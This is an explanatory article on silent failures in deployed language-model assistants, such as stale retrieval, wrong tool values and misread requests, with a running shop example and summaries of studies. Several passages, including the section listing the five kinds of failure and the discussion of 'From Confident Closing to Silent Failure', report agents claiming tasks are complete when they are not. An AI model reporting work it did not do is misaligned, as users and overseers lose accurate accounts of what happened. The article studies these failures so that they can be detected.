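# Silent failures in deployed language models and how they are found

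## What makes a failure silent

A *silent failure* is a response or action by a deployed language model that fails the user while the system raises no error or alert and no check fails. The model may reply promptly and fluently with information that is wrong, out of date or invented, or it may tell a customer about a refund that never goes out. Deployed models also sometimes fail in ways that any monitoring system picks up, such as when a server crashes, a request times out or a supplier rejects a call.

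Take an online shop whose support assistant handles 100,000 conversations a week. On 1 March the shop cut its return window from 60 days to 30 and wrote a new policy page, but the old page stayed in the collection of documents the assistant searches.

### One question, from message to reply

On 20 May, a customer asks whether a kettle that arrived on 9 April can still be returned. The 30-day return period ended on 9 May, so the right answer is no.

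The shop's server receives the message and combines it with the *system prompt*, the shop's standing instructions for the model. The server then searches the help pages for passages that resemble the question and attaches the closest ones, a step called *retrieval*. The model can also request *tool calls*, which are queries or commands to other software, and it uses one to look up the delivery date in the order database. The model generates a reply from all this text, and the server sends it to the customer. Because retrieval happened to return the old page, the assistant says that the shop accepts returns for 60 days and that the customer has until 8 June. The customer says thank you and leaves.

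The log of this conversation would look roughly like this:

| Step | What the log holds | What a normal value shows |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Status 200 | The server accepted the request |
| System prompt | Version 12, 640 tokens | The server loaded the intended file |
| Retrieval | 3 documents, top score 0.93, 48 ms, no error | The search ran and found similar text |
| Tool call | Status 200, 110 ms, no error | The order database responded |
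| Model output | 2,150 tokens in, 71 out, finish reason "stop", 1.4 s | The model ended its reply without hitting the length limit |
| Delivery | Status 200, 1.7 s in total | The reply reached the customer |

Nothing in the right-hand column concerns the length of the return window. The status code is part of HTTP, the protocol web software uses to exchange requests and responses. It indicates whether a request completed successfully, according to Mozilla's *HTTP response status codes*. Latency, the time a step takes, can be the same for a right answer and a wrong one. Token counts measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The error log is empty because no operation ended in an error. The retrieval score does relate to content, but it measures how closely a passage resembles the question, and an old page about returns resembles it as closely as a new one does.

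The usual standard for such logs has the same gap. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording how software runs, list what a log should hold for each model call, search and tool call, including the model's name, the token counts, the reason the model stopped and the type of any error. No item records whether the answer is right. For a retrieved document, the conventions include an identifier and a relevance score but no date or version, so an engineer has to look up whether the page was current. By default the conventions also leave out the messages themselves, because these are sensitive and often large, so a log that keeps the default does not contain the words "60 days".

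Engineers knew of this problem before language models were widely used. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends measuring a service's latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). It counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, and says that only end-to-end tests, which send a request through the whole system and inspect the response, can detect one. These tests are less useful for an assistant because customers phrase their questions in many ways and the right answer changes whenever the shop changes its terms. A test written in February to expect "60 days" would still pass in May while the assistant gave that outdated answer, and would fail once somebody corrected the assistant.

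### Gray failure

Operators of large computer systems use the term *gray failure* for a problem that affects users but goes undetected by monitoring. *Gray failures*, a guide that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now keeps for historical reference, gives an example. A shared system serves three applications, whose average response times are 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. An alarm goes off if the overall average passes 60. One application's average then rises from 50 to 70 milliseconds, a 40% increase that is perhaps enough to break it. The overall average rises to just under 60, so the alarm stays off. AWS calls this *differential observability*, meaning that a user of the system detects the failure but the system's own monitoring does not.

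The comparison with the shop holds only up to a point. The slowed application in AWS's example has its own measurement that shows the trouble, but the customer with the kettle has none, and the reply looks fine to the customer too until the warehouse refuses the parcel. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of eight weeks of incidents in one agent system, Wu (2026) credits the idea of gray failure to Huang and colleagues and proposes the term *fail-plausible* for what language models add to it. The text of an internal error gets into the model's input, and the model turns it into a coherent, fitting and false paragraph. The kettle reply was wrong even without an internal error. Every component worked, but the reply relied on a document that had been true in February and no longer was.

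*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) divides failures in the software that relays requests to models into loud ones, which produce error codes, crashes or failed health checks, and silent ones, which return status 200 and pass every check. The paper notes that counts of known incidents understate silent failures, because alarms put loud failures into bug trackers and incident reports, while silent ones are recorded only if somebody happens to notice them. Its own catalogue has five entries, two of them silent, so it cannot establish the size of the undercount.

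A failure that is silent in this sense, because it set off no alarm, may still lead a user to complain at length. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, use the user's reaction instead. They call a failure invisible if the user gives no overt sign of a problem, which was true of 79% of the failures they tagged in a large set of ChatGPT conversations.

### What a transcript can show

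Such failures don't show up in the indicators, so finding them requires looking at either the transcript or the outcome. The *transcript*, which engineers also call a trace, is the full record of a conversation, including the messages, the retrieved documents, and the tool calls and their results. The *outcome* is the state of the world after the conversation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The assistant may say at the end that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

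Some failures can be seen from the transcript alone. If retrieval had returned the new page, with 30 days on it, and the assistant had still answered 60, any careful reader would have noticed the contradiction. A careful reader would also notice if an assistant announced a refund just after the refund tool returned an error.

In the kettle conversation, however, the page and the reply agree, so the failure shows only when the transcript is compared with a fact from outside it, the change of 1 March. A reader who has not heard about that change will let the reply pass, and so will many automatic checks. For example, Anthropic's guide outlines a test for a refund assistant that requires, among other things, that the response be based on the results of a policy lookup. A reply that accurately followed an outdated policy would meet that requirement.

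In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) measured how much such outside facts can help. They had models query a catalogue service for the number of its 400 records that met two or three conditions, and they rigged the service to mishandle the request while still returning status 200 and a plausible number. Without protection, seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. Adding an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to assess each result, and having the surrounding software block whatever it rejected reduced wrong answers only to 70.8%. When the judge also received the results of extra queries to the same service, wrong answers fell to 6.1%. The extra queries allowed an arithmetic check, because with the other conditions held fixed, the records that meet a condition and those that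 do not must add up to the total. These faults were artificial, but the researchers also tested 15 public research services and found at least one silent fault in 11 of them.

Some failures don't show up in any transcript. Suppose another customer asks for a refund on a broken toaster. The refund tool returns "accepted", the assistant tells the customer the good news, and overnight a payment job drops the request. The transcript would have been identical if the money had arrived. A reviewer can judge every conversation about the return window by checking the current policy once, but has to check each refund separately in the payment records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) documents agents that report a task as complete while the state of the system indicates otherwise. In some of its cases, an attentive reader of the transcript could notice that the agent only read data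 and never changed any, but the toaster transcript contains no such clue. The customer's bank statement does reveal the failure, contrary to the common claim among people who build assistants that only reading transcripts reveals silent failures.

Whether a failure is silent also depends on where a team keeps its log. Pandey and Singh ran a stress test in which a relay between an application and a simulated model provider kept the histories of many conversations in one shared store. With 100 simultaneous sessions, requests overwrote one another's entries, so the text sent to the model was missing turns and included pieces of other conversations. Their continuity score fell from near perfect to about 28%, yet every request returned HTTP status 200, which indicates success. The damage is obvious in a log of the text the model received, but a log of what appeared on the user's screen would show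 every message in the right order, followed by a puzzling reply.

### Prevalence, recall and precision

Suppose that in one week, the assistant wrongly tells a customer they have 60 days in 2,000 of the shop's 100,000 conversations. The *prevalence* of this failure, its share of all conversations, is 2%. An engineer writes a rule that flags every conversation in which the assistant's reply contains "60 days", and it flags 2,500. Of these, 1,600 are real failures. The other 900 contain harmless replies, such as those that correctly explain that the window used to be 60 days or that concern a 60-day guarantee on refurbished machines.

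The rule's *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that really are failures, is 1,600 out of 2,500, or 64%. Its *recall*, the share of real failures that it finds, is 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. In the 400 it misses, the assistant wrote "two months" or gave only a date. The engineer could widen the rule to any conversation that mentions a return. It might then flag 12,000 conversations and catch all 2,000 failures. Recall would rise to 100%, but precision would fall to about 17%, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong in five out of six flagged conversations.

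Accuracy is useless at such a low prevalence, since a rule that flags nothing classifies 98% of conversations correctly. Precision can be estimated fairly easily by reading a hundred flagged conversations and counting the real failures. Recall is much harder to estimate because it requires the total number of failures, which is 2,000 in this invented example but unknown in a real deployment.

Silent failures in deployed assistants come in five main kinds. The assistant may rely on outdated documents or wrong tool results, misinterpret a request, or invent facts and sources. *Agents*, which are models that act through tools over several steps, may report work they did not do. Quality may also drop after a change to the product or to the systems that run the model. Teams look for these failures by reading a sample of transcripts, collecting reports from users, and running *classifiers* over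 the logs. A classifier is an automatic procedure that labels a transcript as failed or not, and can be anything from a keyword rule to an LLM judge.

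## Outdated documents and wrong tool results

The kettle reply was wrong because the assistant read an outdated page. This is *stale retrieval*, in which a search returns material that was once correct but no longer is. The fault can start at any stage between the shop's website and the reply. The customer is told "8 June" in every case, but the repair depends on the stage. Deleting the old page won't help if another part of the system holds a copy.

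### From the shop's website to the reply

A program first collects the help pages, for instance by copying them from the shop's site every night. On 1 March the shop published its new policy page and removed the menu link to the old one. But the old page still exists at its address, and the program works from a list of addresses, so it keeps copying both.

Whole pages are too long to search well, so another program splits them into passages of perhaps 200 words. The new page begins "Terms from 1 March", but the split puts that heading in the first passage and the sentence about 30 days in the second. Unless the program copies the page's date onto every passage, there is no way to tell later which of the two return windows is newer.

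The search index can also be out of date. A model converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a database stores these lists for searching. The index reflects the documents as they were when it was last built. If the shop rebuilds it on the 15th of each month, the assistant answers from February's text for the first two weeks of March, even if somebody deleted the old page on the 1st. A rebuild would have fixed this by 20 May, unless rebuilds had been failing since February. A failed rebuild may well raise an error in the program that runs it, but no error appears in the assistant's conversations.

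Many systems also keep a *cache*, a store of recent search results that they reuse when a similar question arrives. Each entry has a set lifetime. If the lifetime is 90 days and a customer asks on 27 February about returns, the assistant will reuse that day's passages for similar questions until late May without running a new search. A short lifetime doesn't help if the program that deletes expired entries has stopped working.

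If the cache holds nothing suitable, the server converts the question into an embedding too and looks for the nearest passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists of numbers as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Arrows pointing the same way score 1. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a policy document that changes from 30 days to 60, and notes that a question is about equally similar to both versions. Small differences in wording then decide which ranks first. If the old page is headed "How long do I have to return something?" and the new one "Amended terms of sale", the outdated page may rank first every time.

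Some systems add a *re-ranker*, a slower model that reads the question alongside each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. *FRESCO* (2026) is a benchmark for this step. It uses Wikidata, a public database that records when facts started and stopped being true, to find facts that have changed, and pairs them with timestamped passages from Wikipedia articles as they read at different times. Some passages answer the question fully but are out of date, and others are current but don't contain the answer, so a re-ranker fails if it relies only on the wording or only on the date. The shop has the same problem if its newest page about returns is a notice of the warehouse's Easter opening hours.

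Finally, the model writes a reply from the passages it receives. The kettle log listed three documents, and two of them could easily have been the old policy and the new one. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests this situation with artificial business files. The test mixes correct documents with irrelevant ones, ones with a planted error, and outdated ones whose answer used to be correct. The outdated files are in the present tense and have no label such as "archived", so only the date field shows their age. The shop's old page is the same kind of document, and if the server leaves the date out of the prompt, the model has no way to choose between the old policy and the new one.

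Giving a model conflicting documents can be worse than giving it none. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) compared retrieval with putting all the text into the prompt, using two new benchmarks of facts that change over time. Retrieval consistently did better because it filtered out irrelevant text, but both methods handled outdated passages poorly and sometimes did worse than a model with no documents. In *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require reasoning about time, Llama-3-70B scored 77.3 out of 100 from memory, higher than with any retrieval method tested. A standard keyword search lowered the score by 3.5 points, while supplying the right documents raised it to 80.5. The paper hypothesizes that documents with incomplete evidence about dates mislead the model. Newer models have long since surpassed Llama-3-70B, which dates from 2024.

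A model can't reliably answer questions about the shop's policy from memory, because its training data may not have included the policy, or may have included only the 60-day version. It can still answer from memory by accident if it doesn't request a search or the search finds nothing. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on the customs regulations of Bangladesh, tests models from memory, with the right clauses supplied, and with retrieval. When retrieval finds nothing, the software leaves out the block of documents, and the prompt becomes identical to the one that tests memory. In a shop's system, the same design would give the customer a fluent answer that isn't based on any retrieved document.

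### What the log has to hold

To tell these faults apart, a reader of the transcript needs several facts that ordinary logs omit.

| Fault | What to log | What the kettle log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Old page still in the collection | Version and date of each document | Returns page, last edited the previous June |
| Late re-index | Time of the last index build | Index built on 15 February |
| Old cache entry | Whether the result came from the cache, and when the original search ran | Result stored on 27 February |
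| Two versions retrieved together | Text, version and date of every passage in the prompt | A 60-day passage next to a 30-day one |
| No search, or an empty one | An explicit count of passages | 0 passages |
| Wrong tool result | The full result, the time of the query and the time of the record's last update | A delivery date that differs from the carrier's |

Retrieval time is easy to log, but it can be mistaken for the age of the text, which is what matters. In the original kettle conversation, the retrieval time would be 20 May, the day the search ran, however old the text was. OpenTelemetry's conventions cover only a document's identifier and score, so the shop would have to add the text's age.

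An identifier can also mislead when the page changes later. If somebody corrects the old page in June without changing its address, an engineer who then follows the identifier from the kettle log will find "30 days" and conclude that the model misread a correct page. Saving the passage as the model received it prevents this mistake but takes more storage. Version numbers take up less space, but they only work if the shop keeps its old versions. They also help a reviewer who doesn't know about the change on 1 March, because "version 1 of 2" gives them a reason to check what changed.

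### Outdated answers from live assistants

People outside a company can't see its logs, so they test its assistant by asking questions and checking the replies against known facts. Voting rules suit these tests because officials publish them and they change from one election to the next.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. Dewey Digital ran the test for Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, using the exact wording of common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot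 in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Because the 13.9% also includes other errors, it is an upper limit on the share of these answers that stated an outdated fact.

A smaller test earlier in the year gave a much better result. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) checked answers from ChatGPT and from the AI summaries in Google's search results. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the test found no factual errors in 402 responses. Part of Google's improvement may be an artefact, because from about 2 February it often showed only a list of links instead of a summary, and such a list can hardly contain a false statement. The second round also covered three states instead of six. ChatGPT's improvement looks more reliable, but Gardner's October figure for the same product is a reason not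 to assume that it lasted or that it applies to other questions.

Even the error-free answers had a weakness that looks like stale retrieval. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. Most of the omissions were in answers about Arizona, where candidates were still registering. States United attributes the omissions to systems that fetch information only periodically. A list of candidates can be out of date even when every name on it is correct. The total number of failures depends heavily on whether a test counts incomplete answers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that did count them and found that nearly a third of the chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

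The fullest evidence on news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and rated 2,709 replies. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies, most often with sources, and significant accuracy problems in 20%. The report lists outdated information among the most common faults but gives no separate figure for it.

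Its examples resemble several of the shop's possible faults. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 article. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot was asked who the Pope was. It named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same reply, which could happen if an assistant merged an old text with a new one. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. The outdated claim may have come from the model's memory. Without the logs, nobody outside the companies can confirm any of these explanations.

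The journalists also found that assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving stories. Of the replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had significant problems, even without counting problems with sourcing. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account.

The BBC had run a first round six months earlier, with 362 replies compared with 237 in the second. The share of replies in the BBC's sample with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, though ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no gain in accuracy. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary from one of the participating broadcasters. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance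 frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a news report from July, still relied on the 2025 figures. Those figures come from products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and provide little evidence of how often today's assistants make the same mistakes.

### When a tool returns a wrong value

A wrong tool result can mislead an assistant just as an outdated page can. Suppose retrieval finds the 30-day policy, but the order database gives the kettle's delivery date as 29 April instead of 9 April. The assistant correctly adds 30 days to the wrong date and tells the customer to send the kettle back by 29 May.

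*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice wrong tool results. The experiment used 24 tasks from a standard benchmark of tool use, with simulated file systems, share trading, travel booking and other services. In four conditions, software between the agent and its tools broke one call per run, and everything worked normally afterwards. The software made the call time out, removed the tool, rejected the call as if a parameter had been renamed, or let the call succeed but returned a false value of the right type. To produce the false value, it changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. A fifth condition had no fault.

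Six models each did every task twice in each of five conditions, for 240 trials per model. Two of the models repeated the whole set with an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920 trials. Kraishan left out 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

| What happened to the call | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
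|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool missing | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 306 | 26.8% | 63.3% |

(The 306 fault-free trials are those in which the call succeeded. The end states come from all 384.)

Across all explicit errors, whatever they required the agent to do next, agents treated the error as a problem in 91.3% of trials. With a wrong value the rate was 58.8%, which overstates how often agents noticed the fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. If false alarms were as frequent in the trials with a wrong value, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the trials that would otherwise have had none. The measurement is also imprecise. An LLM judge, which was not told whether there was a fault,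 used the agent's next words to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its labels matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 trials both labelled. An agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

The last column of the table shows why checking the outcome doesn't always catch a wrong value. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model reached the same end state only 63.3% of the time, and a wrong value barely lowered that rate. Kraishan's explanation is that a value the agent only reads changes what it reports, not what it does to the environment. In the kettle example, the conversation would leave the shop's database unchanged, and the harm would come entirely from what the assistant told the customer.

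The six models formed three pairs, each matching a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before acting, with a related model that does not. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Across 450 matched pairs of trials with a fault, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the other models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups reached the right end state about equally often. Most of the gap in noticing the problem came from Qwen3, where it was 16.6 points. For Claude it was 6.2 points and disappeared in one version of the analysis, and for DeepSeek it could be chance. Three pairs are too few to establish anything about reasoning models in general.

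The extra instruction required the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. It made no measurable difference. When the tool returned a wrong value, the models treated it as a problem in 60.6% of trials without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kraishan contrasts this with earlier work by Sun and colleagues, in which a short warning did help, and suggests that checking a single result on request may be easier than checking one in the middle of a task.

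All six models are well behind the best available in late 2026, which may detect more false values. But the false values in this experiment were probably easier to detect than typical outdated ones. An agent may detect a random change because it produces something odd, such as more fuel than the tank can hold, while an outdated return window of sixty days looks normal.

### Date filters, version checks and expiry rules

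Since models can't be relied on to notice old material, engineers try to keep it out of the prompt.

A *date filter* limits the search to documents newer than a given date, or ranks newer ones higher. It would have fixed the kettle reply if the dates were reliable. But the date on a page is often that of its last edit, so if a colleague corrects a spelling mistake on the old returns page in April, that page becomes the newer of the two. A strict filter also removes old pages that still apply, such as the terms of a five-year guarantee. The old returns page may also still apply to some orders. If the shop applies the 30-day window only to orders from 1 March onwards, a customer who ordered on 27 February still has 60 days, and the assistant needs the order date to know which page to use.

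With a *version check*, the system records which document replaces which and returns only the current one, or the one in force on a given date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that links the versions of each document and answered 90% of the questions in the VersionQA test correctly, against 58% for ordinary retrieval. But somebody or something has to record the replacement. The shop published a separate page instead of editing the old one, so its software treats the two as unrelated documents. A version check also misses stray copies of the rule, such as the line "60 days to change your mind" in a Christmas gift guide. And if the old page is the only one that explains how to send back a fridge, withdrawing it removes those correct instructions along with the outdated rule.

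An *expiry rule* removes a document or a cached result after a set time unless somebody renews it. It catches forgotten pages, but a page can become outdated before it expires. With a 90-day limit, a returns page that somebody renewed on 20 February would expire on 21 May, the day after the customer asked about the kettle. A one-week limit would shorten the delay, but staff would have to check every page weekly, and they would soon renew pages without reading them or let correct ones lapse. When a correct page lapses, the search may return nothing, leaving the model to answer from what it learned in training.

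None of the three would catch the wrong delivery date, which came from the live database a second before the reply. Kraishan recommends validating values as they enter the agent's context. A simple rule could reject a delivery date that is in the future or before the order date, but the wrong date, 29 April, would pass. Catching it requires a second source, such as the carrier's tracking record, much as Dip and colleagues needed extra queries to expose a false count. The shop would have to run that lookup in every conversation about a return, even though the two dates agree in the great majority of them.

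## Requests the assistant misreads

Suppose the shop deletes its old returns page, so the assistant now finds only the correct one. On 20 May another customer, whose kettle also arrived on 9 April, asks, "Can I still send my kettle back?" The assistant correctly replies that the shop accepts returns for 30 days and that the period ended on 9 May. But the kettle has stopped heating, and the shop repairs faulty kettles free of charge for two years. The customer, who didn't mention the fault, takes the reply as a refusal and throws the kettle away.

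This is a *misread request*, which the assistant takes in a sense the user did not intend, without saying so. The question could come from somebody who had changed their mind or somebody with a broken kettle. The model assumed the customer had changed their mind, retrieval found the right page for that reading, and the reply would have served such a customer well.

Many ordinary questions leave out something needed to answer them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sort these questions by what is missing. "Who was the president?" lacks a year, and "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of three films. Other questions leave out the country, the level of detail or which of two people with the same name the user means.

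### Four forms

The kettle reply served the *wrong goal* because it treated the request as a change of mind when the customer wanted a repair. Potts and Sudhof call this a silent mismatch, in which the answer is plausible enough that neither side notices the problem.

In an *unstated assumption*, the assistant understands the goal but guesses a missing detail without saying so. For example, a customer who lives on an island asks what delivery costs, and the assistant quotes the mainland price without mentioning that it applies only to the mainland. Delivery to the island costs twice as much.

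A *dropped constraint* is a condition that the user states but the assistant ignores. For example, a user asks for a quiet kettle under £40 with no plastic inside, and the assistant recommends a quiet £35 kettle with a plastic lining.

Finally, the assistant may *lose an earlier instruction* in a long conversation. For example, a customer says at the start that everything must have a French plug, and twenty messages later the assistant suggests a toaster with a British one. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel list instruction retention as one of four abilities their benchmark of long conversations tests.

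### What a reader can notice

A reviewer can find a dropped constraint or a lost instruction by reading carefully, because the customer's words are in the transcript. The error in the broken kettle case is harder to find. The reply agrees with the returns page, which is up to date, so checking the facts turns up nothing.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, describe the difficulty in terms of probability. If C is the conversation so far, I a possible intention and R a response, then

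P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where the sum runs over all possible intentions. The first factor depends on how well the model carries out a known intention, and the second on how well it infers the intention from the conversation. Suppose 100 customers send the same message about a kettle, 80 because they have changed their mind and 20 because the kettle is broken. A model that handles every return perfectly but always assumes a change of mind fails 20 of them. A better model can't tell which 20, because the messages are identical. A reviewer can't either, and would see 100 correct answers.

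Often, though, the rest of the conversation holds a clue, and the most useful one is a rephrased request. If the customer writes back, "What if it doesn't heat up any more?", the second message makes the meaning of the first clear. Liu and colleagues cite research on search engines in which people reworded a failed query until it worked. But an ordinary follow-up question can look much the same, and a customer who gives up sends no second message.

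A reviewer can list every condition the customer set and look for each one in the reply. A missing condition is worth checking, but the reply may still meet it. If a customer asked for a kettle with no plastic, the recommended one may have none even if the reply never mentions plastic. To spot an answer to a similar but different question, a reviewer can read the reply before the request and write down the question it best answers. If that question is "How do I change the address on my account?" and the customer asked how to redirect a parcel, the assistant probably misread the request. A reviewer can also ask what would have to be true for the reply to be right. For example, a quoted delivery price is right only for the mainland, and the customer never gave an address. This method finds only possible misreadings, since most of those customers may well live on the mainland.

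### Details that arrive one at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on incomplete requests, reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces called shards. One maths problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards supply the rate, the target and the melting. A second model played the user and revealed at most one shard per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation.

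The instructions covered six tasks: writing code, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each setting, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Scores were 39% lower on average than when the models received the complete instruction in one message. The rewording didn't cause the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the shards together as a list.

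Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Good runs scored only 16% lower than they did with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A team that tests a conversation once and sees it succeed learns little about how well the assistant will serve the next customer.

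Models also tended to answer before they had the facts. In the maths and code tasks, the average score was 30.9 if the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 if it came in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that early answers contain guesses that conflict with what the user says later. These figures can't prove this, because the problems that models answer early may differ from the ones they answer late.

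Another of their tests further supports the idea. When the simulated user restated all the shards in a single message at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when given the same shards as a list in a new conversation, so something in the earlier exchange was still lowering its score. The researchers advise users to ask the assistant for a summary of everything they have told it and start a new conversation with that summary.

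In the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) call their experiment a controlled stress test, not a measurement of natural conversations. In some ways it was easier than real use. The simulated user always supplied every detail in the end, and each conversation was scored on its best answer, so a wrong final answer didn't lower the score if an earlier one was correct. Liu and colleagues object that it was also harder, because the simulated user didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions, which a real customer might do. Warning the models that requests would probably be incomplete raised scores by only about 1%.

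Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with the shards in a logical order. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 92.7 with complete instructions to 48.5, by the paper's figures (the four scores for complete instructions actually average 91.1). As a remedy, they had a second model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, guided by general rules drawn from a few earlier failures, and GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6. This recovery suggests that much of what the user meant was already in the conversation, although the paper argues that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap because what the user leaves out is absent from it.

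Training can help too. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had small models learn from their own behaviour on complete requests. When the details came gradually, these models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. The argument about absent information still holds for the broken kettle, which the customer never mentions, but it doesn't explain failures in a test where every detail eventually arrives.

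### Newer models

Laban's team has since rerun its six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested a wider range of behaviour. Their simulated users added details, changed details they had already given, or switched to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking it. The final message always completed a request from an existing test, so the researchers could score the last answer against a known solution. GPT 5.5 had these scores, in percent:

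| What the user did | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole request at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Added details twice | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Changed details twice | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switched task twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Did all three, twice each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The maths column is based on 200 problems and the software column on only 50, so a four-point difference in software is two problems. Giving details gradually now lowers the maths score only slightly on its own, but it lowers the search score by 19 points. These results aren't directly comparable with the 39%, because the users here added details only twice and only the last answer counted.

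Task switches hurt performance most in maths and database queries. Models often coped right after a switch but did worse once the user added or changed something else, as with the customer whose French plug gets lost. To test whether GPT 5.1 still knew what the user wanted, Tack and colleagues asked it to state the current request after every message in the maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time after two added details and 82% after two switches.

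Misreading explains only part of the loss. When the researchers restated the user's current request in every message, GPT 5.5's database score after task switches rose from 65 to 75, still short of 80. Some agents scored zero on software repair when the user did all three things. At least some of these agents, including GPT 5.1, had run out of tool calls, which would appear in an ordinary log.

### Whether models ask

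A model that asked about unclear requests would avoid many of these failures. Su and Cardie tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. Most models recognised roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when given only the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

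Su and Cardie conclude that models detect the ambiguity but don't show it. That is probably too generous, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but no more than 27% of the ambiguous ones.

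Adding retrieved passages made the models ask for clarification even less often. The researchers suggest that a relevant passage acts as a sign that the question has an answer. The shop's assistant could have the same problem, because it would receive the returns page along with the kettle question.

Models also seem to ask for clarification less as a conversation goes on. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of clarification over several messages, found that models' accuracy dropped sharply at the second message and further at the third, and that most models increasingly failed to ask when they should have. Laban and colleagues cite a study by Shaikh and colleagues in which humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask a follow-up question. Newer models may make fewer silent guesses. In Potts and Sudhof's sample of real prompts, unstated assumptions appeared in 15.8% of the original replies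 and 10.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

### Asking or guessing

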